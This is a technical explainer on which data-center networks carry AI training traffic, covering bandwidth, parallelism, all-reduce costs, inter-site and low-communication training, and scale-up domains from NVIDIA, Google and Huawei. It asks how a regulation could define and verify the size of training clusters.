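# Which Data-Center Networks Count as Training Interconnect: Scale-Up, Scale-Out, Front-End, Storage and Inter-Site Links

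## What networks connect the accelerators in an AI data center?

An AI data center contains many accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A large model is far too big to train on one accelerator, so operators split the work across thousands of accelerators that exchange intermediate results throughout training. Several networks in the data center could carry these exchanges, but they differ enormously in speed, and only some normally carry training traffic.

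A rule that puts duties on large training clusters has to define where one cluster ends and the next begins, which depends on which network links it counts. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for cloud companies that build on NVIDIA hardware, describes a design with up to 64 pods of up to 1,152 GPUs each, or 73,728 GPUs in total, in racks of 72. If a rule counts only the very fast links inside each rack, a building with the full design holds 1,024 clusters of 72 GPUs. If the rule also counts the network between racks, the same building holds one cluster of 73,728. Adding a fiber link to an identical building across the road would double the size of that cluster only if the rule counts links between buildings too.

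Such a rule also needs evidence. The operator who makes a claim about a cluster ("these 4,000 accelerators have no link to those") is the prover, and the party who checks it, such as a regulator or an auditor, is the verifier. Attestation is signed evidence from a device about its identity, software or configuration. Typically, the device signs a report with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for, and the verifier checks the signature and compares the report with the expected values. The verifier then has to trust the manufacturer, but no longer has to take the operator's word for what the device reported. NVIDIA already advertises rack-scale attestation services in its June 2026 datasheet for Vera Rubin systems.

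### Bits, bytes and directions

Network engineers measure bandwidth in bits per second, while chip designers mostly use bytes per second. A byte is eight bits, so 800 Gb/s (gigabits per second) equals 100 GB/s (gigabytes per second). Figures also differ in whether they count one direction or both. A modern link sends and receives at full speed at the same time, so an 800 Gb/s port can send 800 Gb/s while receiving another 800 Gb/s. Port labels give the one-way rate, but accelerator specifications often add the two directions together. The same link can therefore be listed as 100 GB/s, 200 GB/s, 800 Gb/s or 1,600 Gb/s.

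Government rules also differ in how they measure bandwidth. The 2023 US executive order on AI, no longer in force, set its networking threshold in gigabits per second, while the 2022 US chip export rule used gigabytes per second and added the bandwidth in both directions.

### From one accelerator outward

For example, NVIDIA's current flagship rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in 18 trays. Each tray is one host (server) with four GPUs, two CPUs and its own network cards.

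An accelerator's first links are its scale-up links. In this rack they are NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary technology, which joins all 72 GPUs through nine switch trays and a spine of about 5,000 copper cables. NVIDIA's current specification table lists 3 TB/s (terabytes per second) of NVLink bandwidth per GPU. The table does not specify whether this figure covers one direction or both, but NVIDIA has long quoted NVLink bandwidth as the sum of both, which would make it 1.5 TB/s, or 12,000 Gb/s, each way. Scale-up links carry the most demanding traffic in training because GPUs that hold slices of the same model layer swap partial results at every layer, so the group works almost as one device. The wiring comes with the rack, and the operator manages it through the vendor's software.

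Scale-up links are short because copper loses signal quickly at these speeds. *Scaling Fabric Technologies for AI Clusters* (Vallis, 2025), a tutorial by an AMD architect, put the loss over two meters of thin copper cable at 17.75 decibels, which leaves less than 2% of the signal's power. By Vallis's figure for optical fiber, a signal would travel about six kilometers before losing as much. But optical modules are expensive and they fail. Vallis calculated that a hypothetical scale-up domain of 288 GPUs would need 4,608 pluggable modules, which would cost about $18 million, and that one would fail every nine days on average. Even so, the limit on length is loosening, and NVIDIA plans a domain of 576 GPUs across eight racks, with copper and optical connections.

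Inside most host servers, the accelerators, CPUs and network cards connect over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard expansion bus of ordinary computers. Vera Rubin has a faster link between GPU and CPU, NVLink-C2C, which runs at 1.8 TB/s for each CPU and its two GPUs. These connections end at the host's circuit boards and aren't considered a data-center network. They matter here because the network cards attach to them, so data in an accelerator's memory can leave the host through whichever card the software selects, including cards meant for other purposes.

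The back-end network connects accelerators across hosts and racks. Each Vera Rubin tray has eight ConnectX-9 cards for this network, two per GPU, and NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 144 ConnectX-9 ports of 800 Gb/s for the rack. That gives each GPU 1,600 Gb/s in each direction. The network typically carries gradient synchronization, in which copies of a model in training combine their updates. This relies on collective operations such as all-reduce, which sums data held by many accelerators and returns the sum to all of them. The team that runs the cluster usually also runs this network, using specialized tools such as NVIDIA's UFM.

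The switches determine how far the back-end network reaches. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, from a reference design published in April 2026, describes the wiring for a smaller Rubin system with eight GPUs per host. Seventy-two hosts form a unit of 576 GPUs. In every host, the first GPU's port connects to one group of switches, the second GPU's port to another, and so on. Engineers call each of these groups a rail. Traffic between two GPUs on the same rail of a unit passes through one switch, and all other traffic goes through a second layer of switches, the spine. Sixteen units make 9,216 GPUs. The network's links are mostly optical, so they can extend beyond a single rack or row.

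Back-end networks depend on remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU in each transfer. InfiniBand is a family of cards, cables and switches built around RDMA. RoCE, short for RDMA over Converged Ethernet, provides RDMA over Ethernet, the standard network in ordinary data centers. The InfiniBand Trade Association publishes both specifications, according to NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*. Standard Ethernet performs poorly under the bursts of traffic that AI produces. NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, claims that its AI version of Ethernet sustains 95% of the nominal data rate, compared with about 60% for standard Ethernet.

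The front-end network connects hosts to users, management systems and the outside world. Users submit jobs through it, and the cluster uses it to fetch code and data. Each Vera Rubin tray has one card for this network, a BlueField-4 with two 400 Gb/s ports, or 200 Gb/s per GPU. The card has its own processor, so a cloud provider can enforce the separation between customers there, out of reach of the software that customers run on the host. The front-end network reaches every host in the building, and the data center's general network team usually manages it. Administrators configure and repair machines through a separate, slow management network, which has a single 1 Gb/s port per host in NVIDIA's two previous rack designs.

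The ratio of back-end to front-end capacity has changed between generations of NVIDIA hardware. The GB200 rack had 400 Gb/s of back-end and 200 Gb/s of front-end bandwidth per GPU, a ratio of two to one. Its successor, the GB300, had 800 and 100 Gb/s, a ratio of eight to one. Vera Rubin has twice as much of each, so the ratio stays the same. Its front-end bandwidth is still not negligible, since 200 Gb/s per GPU is half the GB200's back-end bandwidth.

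Hosts use the storage network to read training data and write checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model in progress. This network may be separate, but NVIDIA's designs run it over the front-end, where storage is the main user. In the eight-GPU design, each host can send 800 Gb/s into the Ethernet network, or 100 Gb/s per GPU. The first layer of switches can pass two thirds of that to the layer above, about 67 Gb/s per GPU. The storage system provides 400 GB/s for each unit of 576 GPUs, or about 5.6 Gb/s per GPU. The storage servers are therefore the bottleneck, since the network has around twelve times as much capacity. Typically, a storage team manages the servers and the network team manages the switches.

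Inter-site links connect buildings or whole sites over the operator's own fiber or a telecom carrier's, and the team responsible for long-distance networks usually runs them. They have always carried backups, copies of data and user traffic. Vendors have recently begun to sell them for training under the name "scale-across". NVIDIA's *The Network Defines the AI Data Center*, for example, advertises Ethernet technology that spans "racks, buildings, and entire campuses". There is no standard bandwidth per accelerator, because all the accelerators at a site share whatever capacity the operator installs. If an operator joined two 9,216-GPU buildings with a hundred 800 Gb/s links, each GPU's share would be just under 9 Gb/s. Distance also adds an unavoidable delay, since light in glass covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond.

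The scale-up, back-end and front-end bandwidths in the table are for the Vera Rubin NVL72, and the storage bandwidth is for the eight-GPU design. NVIDIA's specification pages don't list latencies, so those in the table are rough engineering estimates, except for the inter-site delay, which follows from the speed of light.

| Network | Bandwidth per accelerator, each way | Latency, one way | Accelerators reached |
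|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | 12,000 Gb/s (1,500 GB/s) | around a microsecond or less | 72 |
| Back-end | 1,600 Gb/s (200 GB/s) | a few microseconds | thousands to tens of thousands; 9,216 and 73,728 in two NVIDIA designs |
| Front-end | 200 Gb/s (25 GB/s), shared with storage | tens of microseconds | all in the data center |
| Storage | about 5.6 Gb/s (0.7 GB/s) at the storage servers | hundreds of microseconds or more, including the drives | usually all in the data center |
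| Inter-site | no standard figure; all accelerators at a site share the links | 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, plus equipment | all at the connected sites |

Each step from scale-up to back-end to front-end costs a factor of about eight in bandwidth.

Even the manufacturer's own bandwidth figures can be out of date. NVIDIA's June datasheet listed NVLink at 3.6 TB/s per GPU, but the company has since cut the figure to 3 TB/s. Amir (2026) reported the change at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Several of NVIDIA's pages still show the old number.

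The rack's "networking bandwidth", by contrast, rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. The 144 back-end ports provide 14.4 TB/s each way, or 28.8 TB/s with both directions added, which matches the old figure. The 18 front-end cards provide 1.8 TB/s each way, or 3.6 TB/s in both, which matches the increase. NVIDIA's table doesn't include a reason for the change, but the most likely one is that the company now counts the front-end cards in the total. A regulator who copied the current 0.45 TB/s per GPU into a form as the back-end bandwidth would be reporting a figure that also includes the front-end cards and is doubled by adding both directions.

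### The names describe roles

The terms scale-up, back-end, front-end, storage and inter-site describe a network's use, not its type of cable. An inspector could not reliably sort a data center's fibers into these five groups by looking at them.

NVIDIA does not name these networks consistently. In its documents, it uses "cluster interconnect network", "compute fabric", "scale out" and "east-west" for the back-end. It calls the front-end the "tenant access network" in one guide and the "converged" network in its GB300 design.

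The networks also use overlapping hardware. A ConnectX-9 card runs either InfiniBand or Ethernet, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*, and the front-end's BlueField-4 ports offer the same choice at half the speed. The BlueField-4 in NVIDIA's storage racks contains a ConnectX-9. NVIDIA sells one type of switch rack for both east-west (back-end) and north-south (front-end) traffic. In the eight-GPU design, storage and management traffic share the same switches and cables, and only software separates them. The use of RDMA doesn't distinguish the back-end network either, because the same design reaches its storage over RoCE, a form of RDMA.

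NVLink comes closest to being an exception. It has its own signaling and switches, and an ordinary network card cannot connect to it. But other technologies can also fill the scale-up role, and Vallis's list of them includes one that runs over Ethernet. The copper spine does not reliably identify a scale-up network either. NVIDIA builds a second type of rack around a spine of the same mechanical form, but this spine carries Ethernet and can connect up to 256 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA classes that Ethernet as scale-out, although it runs in the same place as the NVL72's scale-up links.

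## How much traffic does training send, and which networks could carry it?

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The forward pass runs the batch through the model's layers in order and measures the error in the predictions. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each parameter, a number that indicates how to change it. An optimizer then updates the parameters.

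Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the parameters, the gradients and the optimizer's records, according to APNIC's *GPU fabrics for GenAI workloads* (2023). A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 16 TB, the full memory of 200 H100 GPUs, before it has processed any text. Such models are no longer confined to the largest companies. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining, the long first phase of training, at this scale on shared public machines in Europe. How operators divide the work determines what the accelerators send each other, how often, and over which network.

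### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, the operator runs several complete copies of the model and gives each copy a different part of the batch. The copies work independently until the end of the step, when they combine their gradients so that every copy applies the same update. This exchange is large because every parameter has a gradient, but it happens only once per step. It usually runs over the back-end network.

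Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications inside each layer among several accelerators. Each accelerator computes part of a result, and none can continue until they have combined the parts. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, counts two all-reduce operations per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. In its example, eight GPUs train a 128-million-parameter model and perform a 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds of the forward pass. Each GPU would have to send at about 470 Gb/s for the communication to take no longer than the arithmetic, and a trillion-parameter model is nearly 8,000 times larger. Operators therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain, along with sequence parallelism, a closely related method that divides long texts among accelerators.

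Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive groups of layers to different accelerators. Each group, or stage, sends its activations (the intermediate results of its layers) to the next stage, and the corresponding gradients travel the other way in the backward pass. Only neighboring stages communicate, so the traffic is light. In the tutorial's eight-stage version, each boundary between stages carries 50 MB during a 240-millisecond forward pass. The back-end network can easily carry this, although a late transfer leaves the next stage idle.

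Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts. The model sends each token to just a few of them. The operator places the experts on different accelerators, so each token's activations must travel to the chosen experts and back. Any accelerator may need to send to any other, and the pattern changes with the text. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) recommends tensor parallelism for the fastest links, and data, pipeline or expert parallelism for the slower levels above them. With 72 GPUs in one scale-up domain, operators can also keep much of the expert traffic inside a rack.

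Large training runs combine these methods:

| Method | What the accelerators exchange | How often | Usual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | partial results within a layer | several times per layer | scale-up |
| Expert | activations, to the experts and back | at every mixture-of-experts layer | scale-up if the experts fit, otherwise back-end |
| Pipeline | activations and their gradients | at every stage boundary, for each piece of the batch | back-end |
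| Data | gradients for all parameters | once per step | back-end, sometimes inter-site |

The different kinds of parallelism send very unequal amounts of traffic. In an analysis of a two-trillion-parameter model at Huawei, *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes 53% of traffic to tensor parallelism, 44% to sequence parallelism, 1.5% to expert parallelism, 1.3% to data parallelism and 0.1% to pipeline parallelism. The paper counts 4,992 tensor-parallel transfers of 360 MB each. Sent one after another from a single accelerator, these would take 1.2 seconds at 1.5 TB/s, the current one-way NVLink speed of a Vera Rubin GPU, and 18 seconds over an 800 Gb/s back-end port.

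The smallest shares of traffic matter most for a rule about cluster size, because a network that carries a tiny fraction of the bytes can determine how large the cluster is. Tensor parallelism connects a group of chips that usually sit in one rack anyway, while data parallelism joins hundreds of these groups into one training run with about 1% of the traffic.

Two accelerators in the same run often never communicate directly. *Rail-only* (2023), an analysis of language-model training, found that over 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data directly. An inspector who saw no traffic between two accelerators could not conclude that they were working on different models, because they might be connected through other accelerators.

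### What an all-reduce costs

In the simplest all-reduce, each of N participants would send all its gradients to each of the others, for a total of N − 1 times the data it holds. With 128 participants, each would send 127 times its own data.

The ring all-reduce is far cheaper. The participants form a logical circle, and each divides its data into N equal chunks. In every round, each participant sends one chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own version of that chunk and passes the sum on in the next round. After N − 1 rounds, each participant holds one chunk of the finished sum. The finished chunks then travel around the circle for another N − 1 rounds, until everyone has all of them. Each participant has now sent 2(N − 1) chunks, and each chunk was 1/N of its data, so:

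data sent by each participant = 2(N − 1)/N × data it holds

For example, if four accelerators hold 4 GB each, each one sends 1 GB per round for six rounds, or 6 GB in total. As N grows, this total approaches twice the data each accelerator holds but never exceeds it. Adding more copies of a model therefore puts almost no extra load on any accelerator's link, which is one reason data parallelism scales well.

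The number of rounds in a ring grows with N, and every round has a fixed startup time. Avesani and colleagues explain that communication libraries may arrange the participants in a tree for small messages. A tree needs about 14 rounds for 128 participants, compared with 254 for a ring. For messages of several gigabytes, the ring usually uses the links more efficiently.

### A trillion-parameter example

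Suppose a model has 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and each gradient takes two bytes, so the gradients total 2 TB. The operator spreads each copy of the model over 576 accelerators, or eight Vera Rubin racks. NVIDIA's design for 73,728 GPUs can hold exactly 128 such copies.

Each accelerator holds the gradients only for its own part of the model, about 3.47 GB (2 TB divided by 576). It has to combine them with the gradients from the 127 accelerators that hold the same part in the other copies, so 576 rings of 128 accelerators run at the same time. By the formula, each accelerator sends 2 × 127/128 × 3.47 GB, or about 6.9 GB, per step.

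At 800 Gb/s, this takes about 0.07 seconds. At 100 Gb/s, the front-end bandwidth per GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 racks, it takes 0.55 seconds.

How much these times matter depends on the length of a training step. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) treats ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses 6.2 seconds for Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. With ten-second steps, gradient synchronization would lengthen training by 0.7% at 800 Gb/s and by 5.5% at 100 Gb/s. The real delay could be smaller, because an accelerator can start sending gradients before the backward pass has finished. So for data parallelism alone, an eightfold cut in bandwidth adds a few percent to training time. High-speed back-end networks have other uses, such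 as expert and pipeline traffic, but a much slower network can join copies of a model into one run.

The calculation assumes that:

- The links run at their full nominal speed. If they only reached 60%, the figure NVIDIA gives for standard Ethernet, all the times would be two thirds longer.
- Nobody compresses the gradients. One-byte gradients would halve all the times, and four-byte gradients would double them.
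- Latency is zero. This is harmless inside a building, where even 254 rounds at five microseconds each add up to little more than a millisecond.

The results also depend on how many accelerators share a copy. If each copy ran on a single rack of 72, every accelerator would hold eight times as much of the model and send about 55 GB per step. That would take 0.55 seconds at 800 Gb/s and 4.4 seconds at 100 Gb/s.

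Training traffic comes in bursts. Varble and Soundar's *AMD Instinct™ Network Traffic, Congestion Trends, and Harmonics in Scale-Out Networks* (2026) describes accelerators that all send at full line rate during synchronization and leave the network nearly idle during computation. In the example, an 800 Gb/s port that carried only gradients would be idle more than 99% of the time and average under 6 Gb/s. A network with low average utilization can therefore still be carrying training traffic.

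### Summing inside each site first

Suppose the operator splits the same 128 copies between two sites, with 64 copies (36,864 accelerators) at each. In a ring that ignored this layout, members could alternate between the sites. Every transfer would then cross the inter-site link, which would have to carry 254 TB in each direction at every step.

Hierarchical reduction avoids this. Each site first sums the gradients of its own 64 copies over its back-end network. Each site then has a single set of sums, 2 TB in total, spread across its accelerators. The sites send each other these 2 TB and add the two sets together, and each distributes the result internally. Only 2 TB crosses the link in each direction, which is 16,000 gigabits:

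| Capacity between the sites, each way | Time for the exchange | A 10-second step becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Tb/s | 0.16 s | 10.2 s |
| 300 Gb/s | 53 s | 63 s |
| 25 Gb/s | 640 s | 650 s |

These times rest on the same assumptions and exclude the fast exchanges inside each site. Latency matters more over long distances. NVIDIA says the delay between regions is often 20 milliseconds or more. That delay is small compared with a ten-second step if the data crosses only once in each direction, but in the alternating ring, 254 crossings at 20 milliseconds each would add about five seconds.

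At 100 Tb/s, the two sites lose less than 2% of their time and work almost as one cluster. That capacity is realistic, since a Microsoft executive quoted in Lockwood's *Multicluster training* puts the company's network between AI data centers at up to 400 Tb/s. At 300 Gb/s, training every step this way would be more than six times slower than on a single site of the same total size. Because two sites have only twice the accelerators of one, the operator would do better to use one site alone. The case for using one site is even stronger at 25 Gb/s.

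The amount of data the sites exchange depends on the size of the model, not the number of accelerators. Two sites with a million accelerators each would still exchange 2 TB per step. Bandwidth per accelerator is therefore a poor measure for inter-site links. A bandwidth of 100 Tb/s is ample for the exchange, even though it comes to only 2.7 Gb/s for each of 36,864 accelerators, far below even a slow front-end network.

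The method also works for more than two sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical run across 23 sites, using 4,800 kilometers of fiber to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Neighboring sites would need 6,000 Tb/s between them. Each synchronization would take about 0.22 seconds, of which distance would account for only 0.024 seconds, while the computing in each step would take almost five seconds. Over an ordinary internet connection with an upload speed of 60 Mb/s, a model with 600 million parameters is about the largest that could synchronize in under ten minutes, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

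Instead of using data parallelism between two sites, an operator could put the first half of the layers at one site and the second half at the other. For Llama 3.1, Scher and Thiergart give 16,384 activation values of two bytes per token and about 16 million tokens per step. About 520 GB of activations would therefore cross the link in each step, and the same amount of gradients would come back. This is of the same order as the roughly 810 GB that data parallelism would send each way for that model. But the later layers cannot start without the activations, so delays would do more harm than in data parallelism.

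### How inference differs

When a trained model answers requests, which is called inference, each copy of a large model still occupies many accelerators. They exchange partial results much as they do in the forward pass of training. But the copies do not have to combine gradients as they do in training, so each can work alone. Each copy receives requests and sends back answers as text, which is tiny compared with gradients.

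Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated how much more communication training needs than inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB at two bytes each. If a copy of the model sends and receives that amount every ten seconds, it needs about 2.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> bytes per second, which they round to 10<sup>11</sup>. For inference, they assumed 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, 72 GPUs and two bytes per token, which comes to 1.4 million bytes per second, or roughly 10<sup>6</sup>. Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much communication as inference. They measured a similar ratio in a four-GPU prototype.

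Scher and Thiergart had earlier arrived at an even larger ratio of 1.5 million for Llama 3.1, with 131 GB/s in each direction for training and 85 KB/s for inference in a group of 128 GPUs. Much of the discrepancy comes from inference speed, because their figure implies only about 310 tokens per second per GPU. Faster inference sends more text and narrows the gap, but the gap remains large.

Both estimates describe the traffic in and out of a group of about a hundred accelerators. Training and inference differ much less at the boundary of a large site, because inference traffic grows with the number of accelerators, while gradient traffic does not if reduction is hierarchical. At 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, a site with 36,864 accelerators would send and receive about 0.7 GB/s of text. In the two-site example, training requires 2 TB every ten seconds, or 200 GB/s each way. The ratio of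 training to inference traffic therefore falls from 100,000 at the group's boundary to under 300 at the site's. A bandwidth limit separates training from inference far more clearly around each rack than around the whole site.

Inference also produces occasional bursts of traffic. Loading a copy of the trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, moves 2 TB into the accelerators' memory. This happens rarely, and the traffic goes mostly in one direction, unlike gradient synchronization. Images also need more data than text, but in the prototype their traffic stayed well below training levels.

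Reinforcement learning fits the contrast poorly because it is largely inference. The model generates many answers, a grader scores them, and an optimizer changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Accelerators that only generate answers exchange no gradients. They receive updated parameters from time to time and send back text, like an inference service that regularly loads a new version of its model. The accelerators that compute gradients may also synchronize less often. If generating the answers stretched a step from ten seconds to ten minutes, the 53-second exchange over a 300 Gb/s link would add only 9% to the step time. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing power of very large clusters would go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to spread across sites than pretraining.

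Training small adapters is another exception to the contrast. LoRA, the best-known method, keeps the original parameters fixed and adjusts only a small set of added ones, so the copies have to exchange gradients only for those. If the added parameters amounted to 0.1% of the trillion parameters, the exchange would shrink from 2 TB to 2 GB and take 0.64 seconds over the 25 Gb/s link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge both exceptions and leave open whether bandwidth limits would prevent such training. Their ratio of 100,000 holds for pretraining in which all parameters change and all copies synchronize at every step.

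### Training with rare synchronization

Low-communication training lets accelerators synchronize less often than at every step. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then average the changes in their parameters, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method matched the quality of ordinary data parallelism in models with up to nine billion parameters. A post about the same work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), describes a 12-billion-parameter run across four US regions with 2–5 Gb/s of bandwidth. Other groups have trained larger models. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. The company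 0G trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 GPUs in 20 hosts with the bandwidth of a typical office. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes another run at the hundred-billion scale, with a design meant to avoid the need for every participant to hold the whole model. The largest demonstrations have about a tenth as many parameters as the trillion-parameter example here, and it remains uncertain how well quality would hold up at that size.

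If the two sites in the example synchronized every 100 steps, they would exchange 2 TB once per 1,000 seconds of computing. At 300 Gb/s, each exchange would take 53 seconds and lengthen training by about 5%, whereas synchronizing at every step made training more than six times as long. At 25 Gb/s, training would take 64% longer if the accelerators waited for each exchange. The operator could avoid this wait by dividing the parameters into 100 parts and exchanging one part per step, a variant known as Streaming DiLoCo. Each part would take 6.4 seconds and could be sent while the accelerators computed the next ten-second step, so a 25 Gb/s link would be enough to join two sites of any size. Traffic would average 2 GB/s each way, less than three times the inference traffic estimated above for one site. Scher and Thiergart think compression could probably cut the data by roughly another factor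 of 100. Training would then need about 20 MB/s between the sites, well below what inference would use.

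## Is a scale-up domain one machine or a cluster?

The links in a scale-up domain are the fastest in the building, but it is unclear whether they are links between machines. An engineer may treat the 72 GPUs of an NVL72 rack as a single very large accelerator, while a lawyer may see 18 servers on a network. Both descriptions are accurate, but a rule that counts links between machines would include the rack's internal links only under the second.

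### How a scale-up network works

Every accelerator has its own memory. In a scale-up domain, a program on one accelerator can also read and write the memory of the others, using much the same instructions as for its own. The hardware uses the memory address to find which accelerator holds the data, and no network card is involved. Over the back-end network, software has to hand each transfer to a network card. That overhead is harmless when transferring gigabytes of gradients, but it matters for the frequent exchanges of tensor parallelism.

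In Huawei's accelerators, for example, each core has small engines that copy data between the chip's main memory and a buffer beside the core, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on the accelerators' communication software. The software in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) uses the same engines to send data in pieces no larger than the buffer, which holds a few hundred kilobytes.

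In most designs, dedicated switches connect the accelerators. With only one layer of switches, each switch needs a port for every accelerator, so the number of ports per switch limits the size of the domain. A second layer removes this limit but requires much more hardware. Vallis calculated that for 144 GPUs, it would triple the number of switches and add 10,368 lanes (single high-speed connections) between the layers.

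Some switches also add up the data that accelerators send and return the sum, which is called in-network reduction. Each accelerator then sends its data only about once, instead of almost twice as in a ring all-reduce. NVIDIA says this doubles the effective bandwidth for reductions on its InfiniBand switches, and its NVLink switches use the same technique. A regulator therefore could not use in-network reduction to tell a scale-up network from a back-end network.

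### NVLink domains from 8 GPUs to 72 and beyond

NVIDIA's scale-up domains used to be limited to one server, in which eight GPUs were connected by NVLink switches. GPUs in different servers communicated over the back-end network. "Machine" had an obvious meaning then, because the server, the operating system and the scale-up domain had the same boundary.

The GB200 NVL72, which NVIDIA first shipped in 2024, made the domain nine times as large, at 72 GPUs, and spread it over 18 hosts. The GB300 and Vera Rubin racks kept that size. NVIDIA also sells the Rubin GPU in smaller domains of eight GPUs and, in the NVL4, four, so the chip model doesn't determine the size of the domain.

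NVIDIA has announced three larger systems. A new rack called Kyber will hold 144 GPUs in one domain. The NVL576 will join eight 72-GPU racks through a second layer of NVLink switches, and NVIDIA has built a working internal prototype from GB200 racks. The NVL1152 will join eight Kyber racks and use Feynman, the chip generation after Rubin.

It is uncertain when customers will get any of these. Patel, Xie and colleagues expected NVIDIA to build the NVL576 only in low volume for tests, and expected the NVL1152 to be years away (*Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, 2026). In July, James relayed an analyst firm's report that problems with a circuit board had delayed Kyber (*Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026). NVIDIA replied that its roadmap was intact, but according to Shilov, its chief executive did not address the reported delay (*Nvidia's Huang vows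 to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). For now, the largest NVLink domain on general sale appears to have 72 GPUs.

The numbers in product names are an unreliable guide to size. A modern GPU package contains several dies, or separate pieces of silicon. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA would count dies instead of packages from Rubin onward, so a rack with 72 packages became the "NVL144". NVIDIA later reversed this and renamed the rack NVL72. Kyber is still listed with 576 GPUs in the NVIDIA post announcing the correction, but with 144 in the company's more recent description. The older figure evidently counts four dies per package. "576" has therefore referred both to one rack and to an eight-rack system with four times as many packages. A rule that counts accelerators has to specify whether it means dies or packages.

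### Domains with thousands of accelerators

Google's scale-up network has reached thousands of chips since 2020. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a pod of 4,096 chips in 64 racks. Each rack holds 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid, with copper cables between neighbors. Four chips share a host, so the pod has 1,024 hosts. Each chip has links to its neighbors in three dimensions and forwards data meant for chips farther away, without NVLink-style switches.

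Each rack also has 96 optical links, which connect the chips on the faces of its grid to their remaining neighbors through 48 optical circuit switches. Tiny mirrors in these switches steer light from one fiber into another without decoding the data it carries. Software can change the connections in milliseconds, joining any four racks in the pod into a system of 256 chips, or all 64 racks into one system of 4,096.

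Google calls each such system a slice, and different customers' slices are not connected to each other on this network. On one day in November 2022, 29% of the slices in use had fewer than 64 chips, while 8% had between 2,048 and 3,072. The same pod can therefore be one very large scale-up domain in the morning and dozens of small ones in the afternoon, without recabling. Jouppi and colleagues put the optical switches and links that allow this at under 5% of the system's cost.

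Google's current training chip, the TPU 8t, extends the design to a "superpod" of 9,600 chips, described in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). These chips share two petabytes of memory, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Superpods connect to each other over a separate back-end network, Virgo, and reach storage and other services over a third network, Jupiter. Google separates the same roles as NVIDIA, but its scale-up network connects up to 9,600 chips, compared with 72 in an NVL72 rack.

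The companion chip for inference, the TPU 8i, has a smaller domain of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. Google gave it a different layout because traffic between distant chips is slow in a grid. Data may need 16 hops in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid, compared with seven in the new layout.

Huawei's design is closer to NVIDIA's, with switches between all accelerators, but at a larger scale. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 384 accelerators and 192 CPUs in 48 hosts. The hosts fill 12 racks, and four more racks contain only switches. Each host has seven switch chips, and 112 more in the switch racks connect the hosts. Every chip in this second layer has 48 ports, one per host, so the layer has no ports left for more hosts.

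On CloudMatrix384, bandwidth between hosts is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within a host, and communicating between hosts adds less than a microsecond of delay. Host boundaries therefore hardly matter for a program running on the system, and Zuo and colleagues call the whole system one "logical node".

CloudMatrix384 has three separate networks, which the paper calls planes:

- The UB (Unified Bus) plane is the scale-up network and connects all accelerators and CPUs in the system.
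- The RDMA plane is a back-end network that uses RoCE. Only the accelerators connect to it, and it leads to other CloudMatrix384 systems.
- The VPC (virtual private cloud) plane combines the front-end and storage networks. Each host reaches it through a dedicated card.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger, with up to 8,192 accelerators. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* gives its full size as 128 cabinets of accelerators and 32 of communication equipment. They cover about 1,000 square meters. All links between cabinets are optical, according to Huawei's product page. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026) reports a total bandwidth of 16.3 PB/s (petabytes per second), or 2 TB/s per accelerator. That is two thirds of NVIDIA's current NVLink figure if both companies count both directions. Epoch AI expected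 the chip for this system in the last quarter of 2026.

| System | Accelerators in one domain | Racks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NVL72 | 72 | 1 | shipping since 2024 |
| NVIDIA Kyber NVL144 | 144 | 1 | announced, reportedly delayed to 2028 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 16 | in production |
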